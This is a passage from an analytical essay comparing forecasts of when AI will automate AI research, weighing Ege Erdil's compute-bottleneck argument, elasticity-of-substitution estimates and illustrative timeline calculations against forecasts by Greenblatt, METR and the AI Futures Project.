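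METR's November assessment implied an AI-driven pace of about 1.7x, almost exactly what Greenblatt had associated with those shorter medians. Counting those medians from October 2026 would put an AC in early 2028 and parity in spring 2029. These dates extend his April reasoning and are not his own forecast.

The AI Futures Project reported in August that Greenblatt privately estimated the uplift to research labor at 1.7x. If progress rises as a power of labor speed, and labor four times as fast makes progress 1.75 times as fast, the exponent is about 0.4. Labor 1.7 times as fast would then make progress 1.24 times as fast, which is within the range he had expected for 2026. By the same rule, METR's 1.7x pace of progress would require labor to be about 3.7 times as fast, more than double his estimate.

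## Ege Erdil's case that research labor is not enough

Ege Erdil doubts that AI progress will speed up a lot once AI replaces a laboratory's researchers. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both expect that it will, though they disagree about when the replacement will happen. In spring 2025, around the time he left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, Erdil argued that AI improves through experiments and data from wide use as well as through researchers' thinking. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before would have far more ideas than it could test.

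### His dates and what they are for

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning everything people do in jobs that don't require their physical presence. He put the chance of this happening within 10 years at about 30%. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, April 2025, he named 2045 and stressed that he meant "literally everything". Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize with Erdil, put the date about five years earlier.

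In the March 2025 podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, Erdil also gave a median estimate of about 35 years until GDP grows by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI and then at Mechanize, expected this in 10 to 15 years.

The forecast date for fast economic growth can be much later than the date for the AI that causes it. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast transcript, Barnett says he is only 70 to 80% sure that sufficiently capable AI would raise growth to 30% a year. If the chance is 75%, he must be 67% sure that the AI exists (0.5/0.75) before he is 50% sure of such growth, and he reaches 67% some years after his median date for the AI. His median is therefore 10 to 15 years for the AI but about 20 for the growth. Erdil's two medians may differ partly for the same reason.

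None of these dates is for an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). But Erdil thinks AI research is not much easier to automate than remote work in general, so his median for a SAR is presumably not long before 2045. If RL compute caught up with total training compute around 2026, the compute slowdown would come almost two decades before automated research.

Erdil does not appear to have published a new median since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) includes him in a chart of forecasters and reports that everyone in the group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. His published reasoning predates the models of 2026, so some of his examples of what AI can't do are out of date.

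### How he gets to 20 years

Erdil distrusts forecasts that extrapolate how impressive AI is, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be to do all remote work. He instead extrapolates Nvidia's revenue, which reflects what laboratories and technology companies spend on AI chips. To set the end point, he estimates that Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be remote.

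If Nvidia's revenue doubled about once a year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But when Erdil wrote, annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He considered this far too pessimistic and assumed a middle path in which the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years.

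The AI Futures Project's 2025 model made the opposite assumption about time horizons, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In both cases, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. Erdil cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

The timeline depends just as much on the end point. If AI did remote work for a tenth of what people now earn, $2 trillion would be enough. The slowing trend would reach that in six to seven years instead of 26, because the last doublings take the longest.

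Erdil also estimates how much computation AI would need to replace remote workers. He assumes a human brain performs about 1e15 operations a second. All of Nvidia's data-center chips in late 2024 could perform about 4e21, equivalent to 4 million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 1e26 operations a second in 20 years, around ten times the total for all human brains. He considers 20 years a reasonable default for when AI work overtakes human work in economic importance.

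This assumes AI won't initially be much more efficient than people at the work it has just learned to do. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but Erdil put the advantage at less than tenfold for tasks like those of OpenAI's Deep Research. Epoch AI's later estimate that inference costs fall 5x to 10x a year challenges his calculation, but it applies to abilities AI already has, and Erdil's claim is about the newest ones.

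### Capabilities that RL may not supply

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu estimated that scaling had produced about one major new capability for every three orders of magnitude of training compute. Compute had grown by 9 or 10 orders of magnitude in about a decade, and AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason and write code. He thought compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizable share of world output, enough for about one more capability at the old rate. But remote work might require several, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as people do.

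Patel objected that reasoning had seemed hard too, until developers achieved it with RL that used a small fraction of training compute. Besiroglu answered that this took so little compute only because of years of earlier work on pretraining and on making models faster to run. Agency might also look simple in retrospect, but it could take years of such preparation.

Erdil doubted that the same method would transfer. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned Go without any human games, but people who tried the approach on mathematics had little success, and RL for agency might disappoint in the same way. He also pointed to an experiment in which Claude played the game *Pokémon Red*. The model spent 48 hours stuck in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have told a player how to get out.

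Models have since become much better at long projects. Within about a year of the interview, Claude Opus 4.7 could rebuild a program that would take an engineer weeks. This counts against Besiroglu's rate of about one capability every three years, at least for tasks with good tests. Erdil's doubts about research are harder to dismiss. He argued that benchmark tasks are compact and clearly scored, while researchers deal with vague instructions and large, messy codebases. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had the kind of gap he described, since they lacked judgment rather than engineering skill.

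### Research that depends on experiments and users

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development supplied only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988 (0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year). Companies would therefore gain more by using AI throughout the economy than for research. They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job.

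That example has little bearing on AI research because AI research doesn't involve handling tissue samples. The 20% figure is also no guide to what an AI company will automate first, since the company may care more about beating its competitors than about national productivity. Their more relevant claim is that new algorithms depend on experiment compute. Of the software fields they considered, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around 3x to 4x a year. Besiroglu added that older kinds of software had improved about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware.

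The matching rates could have another cause, such as investors paying for more chips and more researchers at the same time. Patel pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less compute. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, so a badly run laboratory can waste its advantage in chips.

Another reason he expected software progress to slow if compute stopped growing was that many important innovations work only at large scale. Researchers with small computers could neither discover them nor benefit from them. Someone in 2010 would have struggled to imagine which innovations would matter in 2025.

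Data is the other scarce input. Today's models learned from text that people put on the internet over 30 years, and Erdil expects new skills to require data from AI systems in wide use. Automated researchers in one data center could not produce this data through more reasoning alone. OpenAI collects a small amount of it when ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers.

Erdil admitted that "these arguments are not very strong". He saw about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI's algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. If his objections were wrong, he thought runaway software progress was about as likely as not.

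### What ten times the labor is worth

The bottleneck depends on how easily labor can take the place of experiment compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A simpler version of the AI Futures Model's throughput formula, with equal weights for the two inputs, gives research output *Y*:

*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labor, both starting at 1. If *σ* is 1, output is √(*KL*), so ten times the labor with the same compute gives √10, or about 3.2, times the output. If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the same increase in labor gives an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. As labor grows without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero, so output never exceeds 2.

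| Elasticity | 10x labor | 1,000x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 4.5x | 5x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | About 330x | No limit |

The elasticity has a moderate effect on the outcome if labor increases tenfold, but it almost entirely determines the outcome if full automation provides an enormous workforce. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they cited 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that at this value, runaway software progress would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

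METR's formula for research output corresponds to an elasticity of 1. The AI Futures Model's median *ρ* of −0.15 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, and with equal weights its ceiling would be about 100x. Both elasticities are far more favorable to automated research than 0.5 or 0.7, even though 0.87 is numerically close to 0.7.

The elasticity also determines whether automation can make up for flattening. On the invented test used earlier, a compute slowdown cut the yearly gain from 40 points to 16. Software progress supplied 10 of those 16 points. If software progress speeds up in proportion to research output, ten times the labor raises the yearly gain to 38 points when the elasticity is 1, and to 24 when it is 0.5. In the second case, no amount of labor can raise the gain above 26.

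In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), shortages of human labor, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute or data can weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines only the question of when AI labor can replace human labor. It explicitly leaves out limits on experiment compute, so its results don't address Erdil's objection.

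### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. In their model, the elasticity is the slope of this relationship:

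ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

*K*/*H* is research compute per employee, and *w*/*r* is the wage divided by the price of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, based on 27 observations, each for one company in one year. An elasticity this high would allow labor to replace compute very easily.

They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

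An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. This large response to the price gives an elasticity of 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100 times. An experiment of that size now costs ten times as much as one the size of the old largest run, and each employee can still run the same number. The company has not substituted labor for experiments despite their higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

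The estimates therefore differ because of a disagreement about which experiments are informative, and the spending data can't resolve it. Researchers have far more to work with than they did ten years ago if small experiments are informative, but hardly any more if only experiments near the frontier count.

Some of the data are also very rough. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This practically assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later work for Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs that year. A change in the real ratio over time could distort both estimates,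 but an error that was the same every year would not.

The first estimate is not robust either. It falls to 1.49 for data from 2020 onward, with a standard error of 0.67, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling and 1.49 does not. They support the second version by noting that controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer if raw compute were the right input. That is a reason to take the frontier bottleneck seriously, though 27 observations are too few to establish how strong it is.

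Whitfill and Wu also worked out when automated research would cause explosive growth in the quality of algorithms on a fixed stock of compute. With an elasticity below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the added researchers find them fast enough.

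### Whether abundant labor could get around the bottleneck

In May 2025, the AI Futures Project published *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland about what a company would lose if its staff became slower. The paper compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, equal to 10 million years of work by one H100, a common AI chip.

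| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. He argued that if having fewer, slower researchers would slow a company's progress by a factor of ten, then having more, faster ones should speed it up by at least that much. His best guess was a 20x speedup.

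The argument works only if gaining and losing labor have roughly symmetric effects, which depends on the elasticity in the production function. With an elasticity of 1, a company with a tenth of the labor produces 3.2 times less, and one with ten times the labor produces 3.2 times more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first company produces 5.5 times less, but the second produces only 1.8 times more. Someone who agrees with Erdil can therefore accept that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

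Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated this with an example about wheat. A farm with 100 times less water grows much less, but 100 times more water hardly helps. They doubted that AI research sits at such a balance point, because the compute available for it had grown by more than seven orders of magnitude in 12 years without either compute or labor becoming useless. A commenter on *Slow corporations* replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in that time. Whitfill and Wu also assume this in their second estimate.

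One commenter suggested that automated researchers could optimize smaller training runs, of about 1e25 FLOP, so that they could run many experiments close to full size. They might give up three orders of magnitude of training compute, which the commenter equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The objection was that some discoveries may need larger models. Researchers with only GPT-2-sized models might never have learned how to train a reasoning model, because such models are too weak to show whether the method works.

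Another commenter argued that SlowCorp looks so bad partly because laboratories have adapted to today's balance of people and chips. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way to use them. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and would be at less of a disadvantage, so the comparison implies a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. This seems right, and it makes the original guess of 10x hard to rely on.

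According to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute, and they expected to make about a third of their usual progress. With an elasticity of 1, this implies an exponent of about 0.32 for compute. If the exponents for compute and labor add up to one, the exponent for labor is 0.68, almost twice the top of METR's range. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the researchers would make only 6% of their usual progress. Erdil answered that an individual with fewer chips still learns from everyone else's large experiments. Nobody knows what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its compute.

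Abundant labor might also shift research toward work that needs less compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor. The researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought the copies could probably get much more out of the available compute by designing experiments better, choosing projects more carefully, running smaller tests and producing better synthetic data.

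Whitfill and Wu's second model multiplies the number of frontier experiments by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Their conclusions assume that this factor stays fixed. If automated researchers kept improving it, they would ease the compute bottleneck, which makes research taste especially valuable when compute is scarce. More efficient algorithms would not have the same effect in this model. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Patel argued, but they also raise the effective size of the frontier run by the same proportion.

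Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that fixed compute would slow progress but need not stop it from accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more cautious, calling the evidence on compute mixed. It cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a ratio called *r* in three areas of AI. When *r* is above 1, automated research labor grows fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. These estimates don't address the separate concern that chips will run short.

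The strictest version of the bottleneck fits poorly with METR's estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If software supplies half of progress and unlimited labor can only double the software half, total progress can be at most 1.5 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.7 is compatible with METR's figure, so Erdil could be right that limited compute will prevent a much larger acceleration.

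### Other forecasts from Epoch AI

Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues at Epoch AI had much shorter timelines than his. Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* extrapolates current trends to the end of the decade without substantial automation of research. It therefore describes what continued scaling might bring, and does not estimate when AI will replace researchers.

Epoch AI's GATE model covers economic growth and investment in AI. With its median parameters, it reaches full automation in 2034, about a decade before Erdil's own median date for automating remote work, although he is the first author of the paper describing the model. *On Not Feeling the AGI* reports that by default the model adds roughly 30 percentage points to annual economic growth, and that it leaves out regulation and possible loss of control of AI. The 2034 date depends on the model's assumptions, so its authors can expect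 a later date if they think the omitted obstacles matter.

The bottleneck argument by itself leaves room for very different forecasts. Barnett wrote the essay on broad automation with Erdil and founded a company with him, yet when the two compared their median forecasts on their podcast, Erdil estimated that they differed by as much as a factor of three.

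## Which assumptions put automation or flattening first

Erdil's dates imply that people will still be doing AI research almost two decades after growth in RL compute slows. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over that research in 2027, perhaps before measured progress slows. The forecasts depend less on claims about RL than on assumptions about how much an AI has to be able to do, how well its skills transfer and how far extra research labor can make up for scarce compute, and they differ on all three.

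### The forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project has two rows in this table because its forecast dates changed so much in a year. Entries in plain text are what each forecaster stated, and those in italics are inferred from the forecaster's other claims.

| Forecaster | Flattening | Automation | Returns to RL | Transfer | Research labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), December 2025 | Compute slowdown, then slower progress, probably by the end of 2027 | AC in late 2029 | *Steady per tenfold, but compute grows more slowly* | Far more varied RL environments might be enough for nearly all AI research | Valuable, but experiment compute limits it |
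| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *No large progress slowdown before a SAR* | SAR in 2027 | *No separate role* | *Other gains carry over to taste* | AI already makes progress 1.7x as fast |
| Epoch AI (Josh You), May 2025 | Compute slowdown within a year or so | No date | Roughly steady per tenfold in mathematics and coding | Highly uncertain elsewhere | *No role* |
| Ord, late 2025 | Cheap RL scaling ends after one or two more tenfold increases, *around 2026* | No date | Steady per tenfold, but small | Depth in narrow skills, little breadth | *No role* |
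| Mechanize, 2025 | *Falling returns unless laboratories get many more tasks, no date* | AI writes most code soon, *a SAR needs a later method* | Good with enough varied tasks | Broad after training in thousands of environments | *No role* |
| METR (Kwa), February 2026 | Possible wall around 2030 | 99% of research tasks in 2032 | *Part of software growth of 5x a year* | *One curve covers all research tasks* | Output rises with labor to the power 0.12 to 0.35 |
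| Redwood Research (Greenblatt), spring 2026 | Growth in total compute starts slowing by about early 2029 | Parity in early 2031 | Developers had made some of the easy gains by 2025 | Perhaps poor between domains, especially for taste | Valuable even with mediocre taste |
| Erdil, spring 2025 | *Compute slowdown long before automation* | All remote work around 2045 | RL for agency might disappoint | Doubtful for messy work | Worth little without more compute |

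Only Kokotajlo gave dates for both a slowdown in RL and the automation that follows it. Erdil's forecast implies that the compute slowdown comes first, because his 2045 date for automation is long after any plausible date for that slowdown. Ord and Josh You gave no date for automation, so any order attributed to them is partly a guess.

The milestones differ too much for anyone to rank the forecasters by date. For example, Kwa's 2032 date is for automating 99% of research tasks, while Greenblatt's 2031 date is for parity, a weaker milestone. Greenblatt's median for full automation is presumably later than 2031.

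### How far the rivals agree

In late 2025, several rival forecasters in the table mostly agreed on the order but disagreed about how much it mattered. Josh You, Ord and Kokotajlo all expected growth in RL compute to run into limits soon, but Kokotajlo still expected an AC four years later.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because You and Ord addressed flattening returns but not when AI research would be automated. In his analysis for Epoch AI, You thought o3 was very likely not at the ceiling of either scale or capability, and he left open whether better data and algorithms would keep progress fast. Ord came closer to a view on automation. In his summary of *How well does RL scale*, he concludes that developers will get less progress from adding compute than people might have thought, and that this "lengthens timelines", though he doesn't say by how much. He has since studied the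 mathematics of AI that helps to improve AI, including the conditions under which the feedback could become explosive, so he does not treat weak returns to RL as ruling that out.

Judging by Kokotajlo's alternative runs, the end of the RL boost could move his AC forecast from 2030 to 2034 if time horizons grow exponentially. The delay would be much shorter under the superexponential growth he preferred. In Kwa's model, the delay is about three years if software progress falls from 5x to 2x a year. Erdil would expect a longer delay if growth in total compute also slowed, because he thinks better algorithms depend on growing compute.

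Kokotajlo's own forecast included scenarios in which a slowdown matters a great deal. In December 2025, he gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. He also suspected that progress after a late AC might be extremely fast, because laboratories would have accumulated so much compute by then. If so, a slowdown would delay automation but make the change that follows more abrupt.

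Mechanize's forecast doesn't fit this reading because the order depends on the milestone. Automated coding could come before returns to RL fall, but a SAR might not.

The AI Futures Project no longer fits it either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and remarks that benchmark trends have accelerated when people expected them, if anything, to slow. The compute slowdown probably still came first, since two developers seem to have reached it by February 2026. But the slower progress that Kokotajlo expected to follow had not appeared by autumn, and the new forecast leaves little time for it before a SAR. The forecasters changed the order by raising their estimate of AI's contribution to research, and they made no new claim about returns to RL.

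### An illustration of a slowdown and a speedup

This calculation is an illustration and not anyone's forecast. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and assumes that an AC needs 2,000 hours, or one working year, which has been Kokotajlo's requirement since April. The number of doublings is:

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

If RL is responsible for the recent four-month doublings and its boost ends in May 2027, the doubling time then returns to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

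| Pace | Time to an AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month doublings throughout | 37 months | June 2029 |
| Seven-month doublings throughout | 65 months | October 2031 |
| Four-month doublings for a year, then seven-month | 56 months | January 2031 |
| The same, but AI makes progress 1.7x as fast after the first year | 38 months | July 2029 |

The slowdown delays the AC by 19 months, and the speedup recovers 18 of them. A speedup of 1.75x would cancel the slowdown exactly, because it would turn seven-month doublings back into four-month ones. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a speedup almost that large. Greenblatt's private estimate of the uplift to research labor corresponds to progress only about 1.24 times as fast. In that case the AC would arrive in spring 2030, and AI would recover less than half of the delay.

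A calculation like this can easily count AI's help twice. The seven-month trend comes mostly from years when AI gave researchers little help, so multiplying it by 1.7 is reasonable. Multiplying the four-month trend by 1.7 would count AI's help twice if AI was already speeding up progress in early 2026. The same is true of the seven-month pace after the slowdown if it already includes some AI help. If it includes a speedup of 1.2x, only a further 1.4x (1.7/1.2) should be applied, and the AC arrives after 43 months. If it includes all 1.7x, the AC forecast stays at January 2031.

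The calculation also assumes that the speedup would continue after the RL boost ended. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. This makes AI labor a more plausible cause, and AI labor would remain available when RL slowed. But it would become less useful if much of it went into writing and checking RL tasks.

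Exponential growth is another assumption, and changing it can matter more than whether RL slows. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, the AC arrives after 35 months, even with the slowdown and no help from AI. If each doubling takes 10% longer, it arrives after 91 months, at the end of 2033.

Kokotajlo expects the curve to bend upward because of what a time horizon means. On the natural reading, a company should use the model for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for much longer ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Anyone who thinks such an AI is possible must therefore expect the curve to bend upward at some point or define the horizon differently. The bend could still come too late to affect when an AC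 arrives.

The required horizon is also a guess. Kokotajlo's extremes are one month and 100 years. With the slowdown and no help from AI, the AC arrives in December 2028 if the horizon is one month and in late 2034 if it is 100 years. That six-year range is almost four times the delay from the slowdown.

METR's measurements also have two technical problems, which Kokotajlo described in his December 2025 forecast. The people who set the times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so the times for short and long tasks may not be comparable. And because of how METR fits its curve, a model that gets better at some tasks can receive a shorter horizon. He guessed that neither problem makes much difference in practice.

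A bigger problem is that time horizon may not measure research ability. Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report on NewsBreak that METR warned in its November assessment that Anthropic's acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade and not extend to "messy" ones. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are also cleanly scored. A model could reach a one-year horizon on them and still choose experiments badly, in which case the calculation would estimate when an AC will arrive but not when a SAR will.

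### Changing one assumption at a time

In the baseline for the next table, the RL boost ends in May 2027 and AI gives no extra help. Each row changes one assumption, except the last, which limits the speedup in the row above it. The last column compares the AC with the end of the RL boost.

| Change | Forecaster | Date of AC | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | January 2031 | Slowdown |
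| Boost lasts until September 2028 | AI Futures Project, by a rule of thumb | January 2030 | Slowdown |
| Boost lasts beyond June 2029 | Mechanize, if it keeps returns high enough | June 2029 | AC |
| Horizon for work inside AI companies is two to three times shorter | Greenblatt | August to December 2031 | Slowdown |
| Growth in total compute slows in early 2029, and doublings take twice as long | Greenblatt for the date, the size is invented | January 2033 | Slowdown |
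| AI makes progress 1.7x as fast from May 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | July 2029 | Slowdown |
| Scarce compute limits that speedup to 1.5x | Erdil, in the strictest version of his argument | November 2029 | Slowdown |

The AC comes first here only if the boost lasts until June 2029, nine months after the assumed September 2028 slowdown. Every four months that the boost continues bring the AC three months closer. The September 2028 date comes from a rule of thumb in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast that a trend will last about as long as it already has. The faster trend had lasted about 28 months by May 2026, so the rule gives it another 28.

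If the AC comes sooner, automation can come first even with an earlier slowdown. Kokotajlo's August median for an AC was November 2027. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, which also runs to November 2027. If both are right, an AC could arrive before progress slows, and so could a SAR if it comes in 2027 as Lifland and colleagues expect. METR, as quoted by TheZvi, sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, but says it may be missing important bottlenecks.

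The large supply of varied tasks that Mechanize wants could delay the slowdown by keeping returns to RL from falling. But even with steady returns, the compute slowdown cuts the yearly gain from RL compute to a fifth of what it was. To offset that, each tenfold increase in compute would have to add five times as much as before. Even if better methods had doubled the gain from each tenfold increase, a possibility Epoch AI's reply to Ord raises, the yearly gain would be only two-fifths of what it was. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as pretraining or AI labor.

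The compute slowdown is harder to place after an AC. It would come later than an AC if RL compute had been growing only 10x a year, because a hundredfold gap in January 2025 would then not close until early 2030, after all three of the AI Futures Project's August medians for an AC. The disclosures by xAI and Cursor make such slow growth less likely, but they don't settle whether RL compute grew that slowly at OpenAI or Anthropic.

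Weak transfer would delay an AC only slightly but could delay a SAR much more. Greenblatt estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on engineering tasks inside AI companies. Making up that difference would take 1 to 1.6 doublings, or 7 to 11 months at the slower pace. For a SAR, the main concern is taste. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent improvement in modeled taste to get a SAR in July 2027, eight months after they published. If taste instead improved two or three times more slowly, as Greenblatt estimated for pretraining relative to AI overall, the eight months would become 16 or 24, and a SAR would arrive in March or November 2028.

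Both dates fall outside the 12 months for which METR saw no bottleneck. If returns to RL fell in early 2028 and progress slowed, flattening would come before a SAR. Weak transfer can therefore reverse the order in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast even if the date when RL slows stays the same. If skill at checkable tasks did not transfer to taste at all, further RL on those tasks would never produce a SAR, however long its returns lasted.

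The AI Futures Project assumes much stronger transfer. Its forecasters built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at taste, so simulations with fast progress in one tend to have fast progress in the other. In December 2025, Kokotajlo checked his version of the model and found that when AI speeds up coding about tenfold, in May 2030, it has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company. He thought that sounded right, but he was relying on judgment rather than measurement. In the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI typically reaches the same level of taste by September 2026.

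Erdil's assumption about compute affects how much of the slowdown AI labor can offset. Suppose software supplies half of all progress and AI multiplies research labor by ten. Using the equal-weights formula from the discussion of his argument, overall progress becomes 1.4 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1.7 times if it is 0.7 and 2.1 times if it is 1. To cancel the slowdown in the illustration, overall progress must become 1.75 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.7, this takes slightly more than ten times the labor. With 0.5, no amount of labor is enough, because overall progress can't become more than 1.5 times as fast.

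AI may also supply less labor than its running costs suggest. Ord asks whether a model benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time. If it benefits less, a lab that spends ten times as much on inference gets less than ten times the research labor. On the other hand, Lifland notes that the AI Futures Model leaves out a possible shift to research that needs less experiment compute.

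Even the strict limit delays the AC in the illustration only from July to November 2029. If Anthropic's total pace were 1.5 times the historical rate instead of twice, the taste extrapolation would give a SAR in about October 2027 instead of July 2027. Both delays are far too small to explain Erdil's date of around 2045. That date depends more on his doubts about transfer, his assumption that growth in AI spending will slow with each doubling, and his milestone, which requires AI to do all remote work.
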